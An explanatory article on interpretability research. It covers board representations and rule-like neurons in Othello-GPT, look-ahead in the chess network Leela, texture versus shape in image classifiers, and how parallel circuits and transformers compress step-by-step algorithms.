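The second row hardly changes between layers. A probe that identified the empty squares but guessed the disc colours would be about 73 per cent accurate, because discs cover just over half the board, averaged over a game. The linear probe for black and white seems to have learned little more than that.

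### Editing the board

Both teams also changed the board that the probes read, to test whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the running state step by step until their probe read a different position. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" at a chosen square, in every layer, to turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own.

They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's eight highest-scoring moves and counted the legal moves missing and the illegal ones included. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.10 with one. Li and colleagues' more complicated method gave 0.12. Li and colleagues' edits had also worked for positions that no legal game can reach. The network could not have learned to handle these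 by linking particular move sequences to replies, because no legal sequence leads to them.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked whether the network has a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that their probe used in layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, which is chance for three options, compared with 99.4 per cent for the original. A linear probe could therefore find no other copy at that layer.

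In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

The representation is also more compact than 64 separate squares would suggest. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that it factors into vectors for the squares, vectors for the colours, and a matrix that binds the two. They could recover the ordinary linear probes from these parts. Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe and found that the factored one needed 58 per cent as many parameters as the ordinary one and was almost as accurate, at 99.2 per cent compared with 99.4.

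### How the network could work out the position

A short program for this task would replay the game, placing a disc and flipping the trapped ones at each move, with each step depending on the one before. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as the game has moves to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move in time, because that board is complete only in the later layers.

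Empty squares are easy to find because discs never leave the board, so any square where someone has played is occupied. Attention heads in the first layer copy the past moves to the current token, and a probe applied right after these heads could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves.

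Disc colours are harder to work out because moves flip discs. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this representation for one disc, the network's predictions largely matched the board on which that disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors on average compared with 1.69 for an unedited network. They did not find out how the network computes which discs to flip.

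### The 2024 report on local rules

In 2024, a team published an interim report on their attempt to reverse-engineer how the network computes the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single short algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues cited this work in support of their own conclusion about arithmetic.

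The main example of a rule concerns A4, B4, C4 and D4, four squares in a line from the edge of the board. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the first two layers push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right when the move at A4 has just trapped the discs at B4 and C4. But the rule ignores the discs' colours. If the move trapped discs only along a diagonal, B4 might still belong to the player whose turn it is, and the rule would push it the wrong way. Later layers corrected these errors, so the network took more layers to reach the right board.

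The team also followed a game through the layers and found that the probe's reading of a square often moved towards one answer and then back towards another. They took this as a sign that the network was adding up many rules that are usually but not always right, with some cancelling the mistakes of others.

For the second half of the network, the team listed the patterns that make a move legal. Three lines of seven squares lead away from a corner, for example, and a move there can trap one to six discs along each, which gives 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036 patterns, 15 to 18 for each square.

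They then looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a set of patterns is on the board. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines how often one of the patterns is present when the neuron is active with how often the neuron is active when one of the patterns is present. A perfect match scores 1. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, and each responded only to patterns that make one particular square a legal move. Neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all the patterns at this threshold, and 90.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. This criterion is much stricter than the 60 per cent overlap that Nikankin and colleagues used for arithmetic neurons.

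The team switched off the pattern neurons to test their effect. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the square that a neuron's patterns make legal by 1.5 per cent on average and changed the other squares by only 0.03 per cent. In layer 7, the last layer, it raised the square's probability by 15 per cent. Pattern neurons in the middle layers therefore make legal moves more likely, while those in the last layer make them less likely. The team suggested that the last layer does this because training on random moves rewards equal probabilities. If there are ten legal moves, each should get 10 per cent, and a square that several patterns support might otherwise get too much.

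The network also seems to use rules that are not about patterns. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corners cannot be legal in the first few moves but often are near the end. The network gave higher logits to illegal squares next to an occupied square than to other illegal squares. This fits a rule that legal moves are next to a disc, though being next to a disc is not enough to make a move legal.

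All 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence in the rules of Othello, so it is unclear whether a network that contains the whole list has learned the short rule. The team noted that Othello-GPT, despite its millions of parameters, makes mistakes that a simple program would not. They thought these mistakes might come from unusual positions that its heuristics handle badly, but did not test this. They also worried that the network was too large for the task. It may have had room to learn many separate rules that a smaller network would have had to compress.

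### Do single neurons carry out the rules?

Singh and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2024 report, tried to find such rules automatically. They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether E2 is empty. If the tree predicts well, the neuron follows a rule that people can read.

The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Such neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, which turn the state of the board into legal moves. In layers 0 to 4, which compute the state of the board, the computation seemed to be spread over many neurons. The A4 rule comes from those early layers, so it may not be typical of how the network computes the board.

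They also tested the rules by intervention. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one of the patterns, and then compared positions where only that pattern made the square legal with positions where only the other did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the results were:

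| Probability of the square fell below | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% of positions |
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% of positions |

The neurons therefore affect the patterns that their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of positions, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability without these neurons, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

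A rule that describes when a neuron is active may also misdescribe what the neuron does. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their activity signals that the square G2 has just flipped. Of the top four, two wrote "G2 is theirs" to the running state, as expected, and the other two had different functions related to G2. They also mention Jim Maar (2025), who found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next. These circuits don't work as independent local rules, and no decision tree for a single neuron could capture them.

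*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division, in which early layers represent fixed features such as the edges of the board and deeper layers represent the discs that change. This evidence comes from comparing neurons' weights with probes, so it shows what the layers represent but not how they compute it.

### A board that heuristics compute

The evidence for a world model is compatible with the evidence for a bag of heuristics. The edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to make its predictions. The neuron studies examine how the network computes the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board, and heuristics could carry out both steps. The board would then play the same role as the sum in Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic, a value that many partial rules help compute and that later parts of the network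 use.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give further evidence that networks represent the board separately from the rules that act on it. They trained transformers on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. When the researchers edited a network's representation of the board in one game, probes trained on the other game worked almost as well as probes trained on the same game. The networks therefore used largely the same board representation for both games. Many opening sequences are legal under both sets of rules, and for these the researchers could control which rules the network applied by steering a mechanism in its middle layers.

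They also trained a network on two games with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. The network learned the same board structure for both games, but in different orientations. The similarity between the two board representations was about 0.03 at first and rose to 0.98 after a single rotation for each layer, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

However, Othello-GPT doesn't always need the complete board. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, most squares are filled and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a few simple cues may be enough. When the researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board in these late positions, its predictions still changed to match, so it seems to use both the simple cues and the board.

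The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues cite a test in which an Othello-GPT trained on championship games treated the same position as different states when different openings led to it.

### A chess model that tracks the player

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) repeated the experiment with chess, training a model only to predict the next character in the text of real games. Linear probes could read the board position from the model's activations, and Karvonen could change its predictions by editing the position represented there.

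In real games, unlike random ones, players choose their moves for a reason and differ in skill, so knowing a player's skill helps predict their next move. Karvonen found that the model estimates the players' skill from the moves so far. When he added a vector derived from this estimate to the activations, the model's win rate rose by a factor of up to 2.6. The model normally played below its ability because it was trained to predict players of every level.

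### Does Leela look ahead?

A chess player also needs to know what will happen after a move. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In play, a search program uses the network to explore sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network gives a probability for every legal move in a position in a single pass, and it still reaches a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It could do this by working out what would follow each move, or by recognising moves that usually turn out well, such as a knight move that attacks two pieces at once. The difference matters beyond chess because planning towards a goal requires some form of look-ahead.

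Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles with a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those, and the ones that Leela itself failed to solve, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers call these the first, second and third moves.

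If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the third move before it chooses the first. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activity from the changed position into Leela's processing of the original, one square and one layer at a time.

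They measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other moves. Replacing the activity in layer 10 at the square where the third move lands, such as h4, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they excluded the landing squares of the first and third moves and the square they had changed, and took the largest effect at any of the remaining 61 squares. It averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

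Next, the researchers looked for the components that use this information. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network needs it for its decision. Setting the single attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

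Other heads follow how a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" connects squares that a rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example puzzle, they would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 but still let them connect h4 to the square the rook came from. The network could then represent the rook's move to h4 but not what the rook would attack from there. In 60 per cent of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

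A probe trained to predict where the third move lands reached 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The patching and head experiments identified the same squares.

Some of these results would look the same if the network recognised a familiar sacrifice as a single pattern that includes h4, which it might. The experiment with the piece heads is the hardest to explain this way, because it blocks only the consequences of the third move. But Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the exact algorithm, tested only one line of play, and chose unusually complex positions. In 83 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in their other puzzles.

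### How far the look-ahead goes

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer sequences. Activity at the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe could still predict the seventh move (the player's own fourth) better than chance, but not well, so Cruz places the limit of the look-ahead around there.

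Leela's look-ahead mechanism depends on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 was the most important in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the third move lands elsewhere. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no single head stood out. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near. An ordinary search program would treat all these cases the same way, so Leela's look-ahead seems to consist partly of specialised mechanisms for particular tactics.

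Cruz also used 609 puzzles to test whether Leela represents more than one line of play, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. When Cruz corrupted the squares that matter for one line, the network often switched to the alternative, which suggests that it represents both.

Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, it first favored queen moves, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move after layer 12, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. These early choices look like increasingly sophisticated heuristics. In a tournament between versions of the network stopped at different layers, the rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, but the complete network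 reached 2,268.

In other puzzles, Leela had the right move in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same selection criteria that gave 23,601 solved ones. In 87 per cent of them, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Leela still looked ahead in these puzzles. Repeating the patching, attention and probing experiments gave similar patterns to those in solved puzzles, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Leela's separate estimate of who will win also favoured the position after the right move in 97 per cent of cases.

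In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, so the neurons that follow them must have displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour safe features of a position, such as a well-protected king, over aggressive ones. When they steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They argue that playing safe is sensible in most positions but wrong in these rare ones, and that the network learned both this habit and the look-ahead in training.

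## Do image classifiers recognise objects or add up local textures?

Researchers argued that image classifiers can succeed by adding up many weak cues before anyone made that case for networks trained on arithmetic or Othello. An image classifier assigns a photograph to a category such as "flamingo" or "typewriter". Most of the classifiers in this debate were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the right category is among the network's five highest logits.

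The usual view at the time was that early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise a car from its parts. The rival view was that the network adds up evidence from small patches of the image, such as fur or printed letters, and makes little use of where they are.

### A classifier that ignores arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, an image classifier that can't use the arrangement of distant parts. They started from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN). Each neuron in a CNN takes input from a small window of the layer below, so neurons in later layers respond to larger areas of the image. Brendel and Bethge shrank most of these windows to a single position, so even in BagNet's last layer, each neuron responds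 only to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels wide.

BagNet classifies an image in three steps:

1. Its layers turn each patch into 2,048 numbers.
2. A linear classifier turns those numbers into a score for every category.
3. The network averages each category's scores over all patches to get the logits.

The average ignores where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

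| Patch width | Share of the image's area | Top-5 accuracy | Correlation with the logits of VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% | 0.88 |

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the same networks and reports the 70.0 per cent figure, along with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 17-pixel version matches AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. Before deep learning, methods that also counted local features had reached at most 75 per cent.

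Because BagNet adds up its patch scores, it is easy to see what a decision depended on. BagNet often recognises the tench, a large fish, by fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognises book jackets by their lettering, so it confuses them with printed T-shirts. Brendel and Bethge also replaced every patch score in the 33-pixel BagNet with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The model then only counted the patches that supported each category, yet its top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original for some thresholds.

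These patch scores are heuristics in the same sense as the arithmetic neurons, but only the way BagNet combines them is transparent. A deep network still computes each score, and we can't tell from the averaging how that network recognises a finger.

### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNet?

BagNet's accuracy shows that local patches are enough to classify most ImageNet images, but an ordinary network could reach the same answers differently. BagNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 both average over positions before classifying, although each position in ResNet-50's last layer can carry information from a much larger area of the image. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNet's behaviour with that of ordinary networks.

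The correlations in the table are weak evidence, since any two accurate classifiers will tend to give high logits to the same categories. In a more informative test, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images while roughly preserving their local patterns. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The method doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, two newer types of network, for reasons researchers did not fully understand.

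Another test used the fact that separate patches cannot interact in BagNet. If L is the logit of a category, then for parts of an image that are far enough apart:

L(image) − L(image with all parts masked) = sum over parts of [L(image) − L(image with that part masked)]

If a classifier only adds up evidence from separate parts of an image, and masking a wheel lowers the logit for "bicycle" by 2 while masking the saddle lowers it by 1, then masking both must lower it by 3. Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary networks for this by masking about a quarter of each image and measuring how well the effect of masking several parts together correlated with the sum of their separate effects. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. They interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

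They also used BagNet to find the 100 most important squares of 8 × 8 pixels in an image, about 13 per cent of its area, and hid them from other networks. Masking the 17-pixel BagNet's choices lowered the average probability of the leading category to 0.15 in VGG-16 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Masking the squares chosen by four standard methods, which had access to the tested networks' internals, lowered it less. The networks therefore depend on many of the same places in an image as BagNet, though they may combine the evidence from those places differently. Together, the tests suggest that VGG-16 works much like a bag of local features and that the deeper networks do so only partly.

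### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested classifiers on images whose shape and texture conflicted. They made 1,280 of these images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave the cat image a 64 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant.

Ten people and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The people were told there was no right answer. Geirhos and colleagues kept only the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched each.

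| Who or what classified the images | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 81% | 19% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. The new textures gave no information about which object was in the image, so a network had to use larger shapes. BagNet did much worse than ResNet-50 when trained and tested on these images. Its 9-pixel version got 10.0 per cent top-5 accuracy and its 33-pixel version 48.9 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent for ResNet-50. The gap between the last two figures measures how much a network can gain from relations over longer distances.

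The same architecture can therefore learn either strategy, depending on its training images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ordinary ImageNet images rely on textures because textures are enough for the task. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was also more robust to almost every kind of distortion they tried except blurring, which suggests that shape is the more reliable cue. However, later work cited in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that stylised training may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape, and that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

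### Newer models and a different test

The networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015. Burgert and colleagues cite studies that found less texture bias in vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from the whole image. Other studies they cite found that vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, use shape in a more human-like way. They also cite a 2020 study that found texture bias comes mainly from training objectives and from how researchers crop and alter the training images, and less from architecture.

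They criticise the cue-conflict test itself. The elephant skin includes colour and bits of contour as well as texture, and style transfer spreads it over the background, so it covers more of the image than the cat's outline does. People answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape. A network may also follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on that cue in ordinary photographs.

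These objections weaken the comparison between people and networks more than the one between the two versions of ResNet-50. Both versions classified the same texture-heavy images, yet their shape shares differed by almost 60 percentage points.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the 16 categories and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

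| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision-language model) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The small tiles reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than the smoothing filter did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. CLIP's results were closest to people's in every column. The transformer did about as well as the ResNet-50 trained with modern methods, so attention may matter less than the training recipe.

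The comparison between shape and texture is slightly uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a filter of almost the same strength left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could confuse a network by themselves. They acknowledge that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways.

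The results are also consistent with much of the bag-of-features account. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the nine tiles of the 3 × 3 grid, each about 75 pixels wide, were shuffled, but it lost most of its accuracy when the tiles were 37 pixels wide. This suggests that it used features larger than BagNet's patches, but that their positions in the whole image mattered much less. These features can reasonably be called local, though they were probably not textures.

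The cues a classifier relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied more on colour when trained on medical images, while networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, which often defines categories such as fields.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went beyond these experiments by looking inside a network, InceptionV1, to see how it detects local shapes. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the architecture that favoured texture in the cue-conflict test. They were answering sceptics who thought that networks respond mainly to texture, local structure or patterns that people can't see.

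Their clearest example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer that detect curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated an image of a curve and found that one neuron's activity faded as the next one's rose. Curves they drew themselves produced activity up to 24 standard deviations above a neuron's average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference.

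Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated one of the neurons. The images that activated it strongly were reliably curves. But strong activity is rare, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's total activity. The researchers attribute the rest to subtle curves that he missed and to misfires on noisy images. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activity by several standard deviations, so the detectors are far from exact.

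The weights show how the network detects curves. Earlier layers detect edges, then lines, then short curves. A curve neuron has positive weights for short curves aligned with its preferred arc at each position, and negative weights for curves that bend the opposite way. All ten neurons in the family use this pattern, rotated to different angles, so one rule mostly describes them all. The exceptions are many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues don't understand.

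Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by rebuilding the circuit without copying the trained weights. They wrote a small program that set about 50,000 weights across five layers according to the rule. The resulting neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations. They worked less well when colour and texture varied, so the trained network must contain adjustments that the rule leaves out.

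This procedure is organised, and people can read and rebuild it, which is strong evidence that a vision network is not just an unstructured collection of rules. It is not a clean algorithm in the strict sense, because there is no exact answer to whether a smudged line in a photograph is a curve. It is also compatible with BagNet, because a curve is a local feature, and a network could detect curves this way and then add up the evidence from them regardless of their positions.

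### Parts in the right places

A few circuits in the later layers of InceptionV1 do depend on how parts fit together. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Another circuit, for dogs' heads, has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to both directions. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck.

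This surprised Olah and colleagues because a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been an easier way to detect a dog. Neurons that worked that way would respond as strongly to a scrambled dog as to a real one. When the researchers removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. But more direct connections also run from parts such as eyes and fur to the later head detectors, so the network may use both how the parts are arranged and which parts are present.

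The later layers are harder to interpret. After the car neuron, the network spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs, and one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, to InceptionV1's early layers. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features. As with modular addition, a network can look more disorganised than it is when studied one neuron at a time.

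## Can an exact algorithm look like many separate rules, or be unreadable to people?

Some of InceptionV1's neurons looked uninterpretable until Gorton described the same activity in different units. Nothing in the network had changed, so whether people can read a computation is a separate question from whether the computation is clean. All four combinations of exactness and legibility occur:

| | Readable | Hard to read |
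|---|---|---|
| Exact | The school method of carrying | A 64-bit adder written as separate checks on the input digits |
| Approximate | "Choose the larger numeral" | Image patterns that predict the category but that people can't see |

### An adder with no visible carrying

In binary, every digit is 0 or 1. Adding 3 (011) and 5 (101) by the school method produces a carry in the rightmost place, which causes one in the second, which causes one in the third, and the answer is 1000, or 8. With this method, you have to work out each carry before the next.

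Chip designers avoid the wait by computing all the carries at once. Number the places from 0 on the right, and let a₀, a₁, a₂ and b₀, b₁, b₂ be the digits of the two numbers. Place i generates a carry by itself if both digits are 1, so gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ. It passes on a carry that arrives from the right if at least one digit is 1, so pᵢ = aᵢ OR bᵢ. The carries into places 1, 2 and 3 are then:

c₁ = g₀

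c₂ = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀)

c₃ = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀)

None of these formulas uses another carry. For 3 + 5, g₀, p₁ and p₂ are 1 while g₁ and g₂ are 0, so the last term of each formula is 1 and all three carries are 1. Longer numbers need more terms but no more steps if a single AND or OR can take many inputs.

If a researcher found the three terms of c₃ as three neurons and didn't know the formula, the neurons would look like overlapping rules that each work some of the time. Of the 64 pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, 28 have a sum of at least 8 and need this carry. The first rule, which amounts to "both numbers are at least 4", covers 16 of them, the second adds 8 and the third adds the last 4. Switching off the first rule breaks only 10 sums, because the other two rules cover the remaining 6. This exact algorithm therefore shows partial damage similar to what Nikankin and colleagues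 saw when they switched off one arithmetic heuristic in Llama-3-8B.

### Why transformers work in parallel

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and an attention head can read only what earlier layers have written. If layer 20 finishes a result for one token, the next token can use it in layer 21 at the earliest, and the token after that can build on it in layer 22. Each step that depends on the previous one therefore takes at least one layer. The neurons in layer 20 can't use their own output for the previous token, because it doesn't exist yet when they run. A network could repeat the procedure only by having a new copy in a later layer for each step.

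Othello-GPT can't replay a game with a single module that computes which discs each move flips, because that module would need its own earlier outputs as input. The network has to work from partial results or compute many things in parallel.

Parallel methods suit some tasks better than others. Fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates can add numbers of any length without becoming unreasonably large, but they can't multiply them or compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. They can do both if they also have gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1, which is closer to what neurons do.

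### Shortcuts that transformers learn

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how far a shallow network can compress a step-by-step computation. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, whose next state depends only on its current state and the next input. The simplest example in their study holds one bit and flips it whenever the input is "toggle". They define a shortcut as a network that gives the right states for a sequence of T inputs and whose depth grows more slowly than T. Its width must also stay moderate, since a wide enough network could memorise every sequence.

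"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs. The network combines the effects of the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one remains, so 100 inputs take seven rounds. Many automata need only a fixed depth because, by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem in algebra, they can be broken down into counters and resettable memories. One layer is enough for the toggle, since attention can count the toggles and the neurons can work out whether the count is odd or even. Other automata, including the one that tracks reorderings of five objects, have no shortcut of fixed depth and moderate width unless two classes of problem that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

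The proofs show that shortcuts exist, but training might not find them, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99 per cent of the states right on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so memorising sequences can't explain this accuracy. In a task about moving along a line with a wall at each end, some attention heads picked out the latest contact with a wall, as in one of the proofs. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the trained networks match their constructions in general.

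The learned shortcuts were also brittle. In training, half the inputs to the toggle task were toggles, and accuracy fell when the researchers changed that proportion or made the sequences longer. Fewer than one in a million sequences of 100 such inputs have more than 75 toggles. If the neurons learn separately whether each count is odd or even, they can't handle counts that were missing from training, and accuracy did fall on unusual counts. A recurrent network, which processes one input at a time and updates its state, made no errors on either test. Neither did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state while attending mainly to recent tokens. Counting the toggles and then checking whether the count is odd is a clean algorithm, but the trained version seems to do the second step by memorizing which counts are odd.

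### When a set of rules counts as one algorithm

The three-bit adder can't add four-bit numbers, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs. Adding numbers of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. The circuits in a family don't have to resemble one another, and a family with arbitrary answers built into each circuit could even solve problems that no program can. Complexity theorists therefore call a family uniform if a single program can generate the circuit for any length, usually within a limit on time or memory.

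The adders are uniform. For each place i, the program writes one term for every place j to its right. The term is true if place j generates a carry and every place between j and i passes it on. This suggests that a collection of rules in a trained network is one algorithm, carried out in parallel, if a short program can generate them all. The 1,036 Othello patterns meet this criterion because three nested loops, over squares, directions and numbers of trapped discs, can print them all.

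The criterion is harder to apply to a trained network than to a family of circuits. Othello-GPT handles only one size of board, and its weights store each pattern separately, without the loops. Damage to its rules for one corner may not affect the other corners, whereas a mistake in the program would affect them all.

### Features that people can't see

A network may also rely on concepts that people don't have. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such concepts in image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give the wrong answer. Most earlier work had treated these errors as flaws caused by limited training data or by the huge number of possible images.

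Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that isn't robust helps classify unaltered images, but an adversary can make it point to the wrong category on average.

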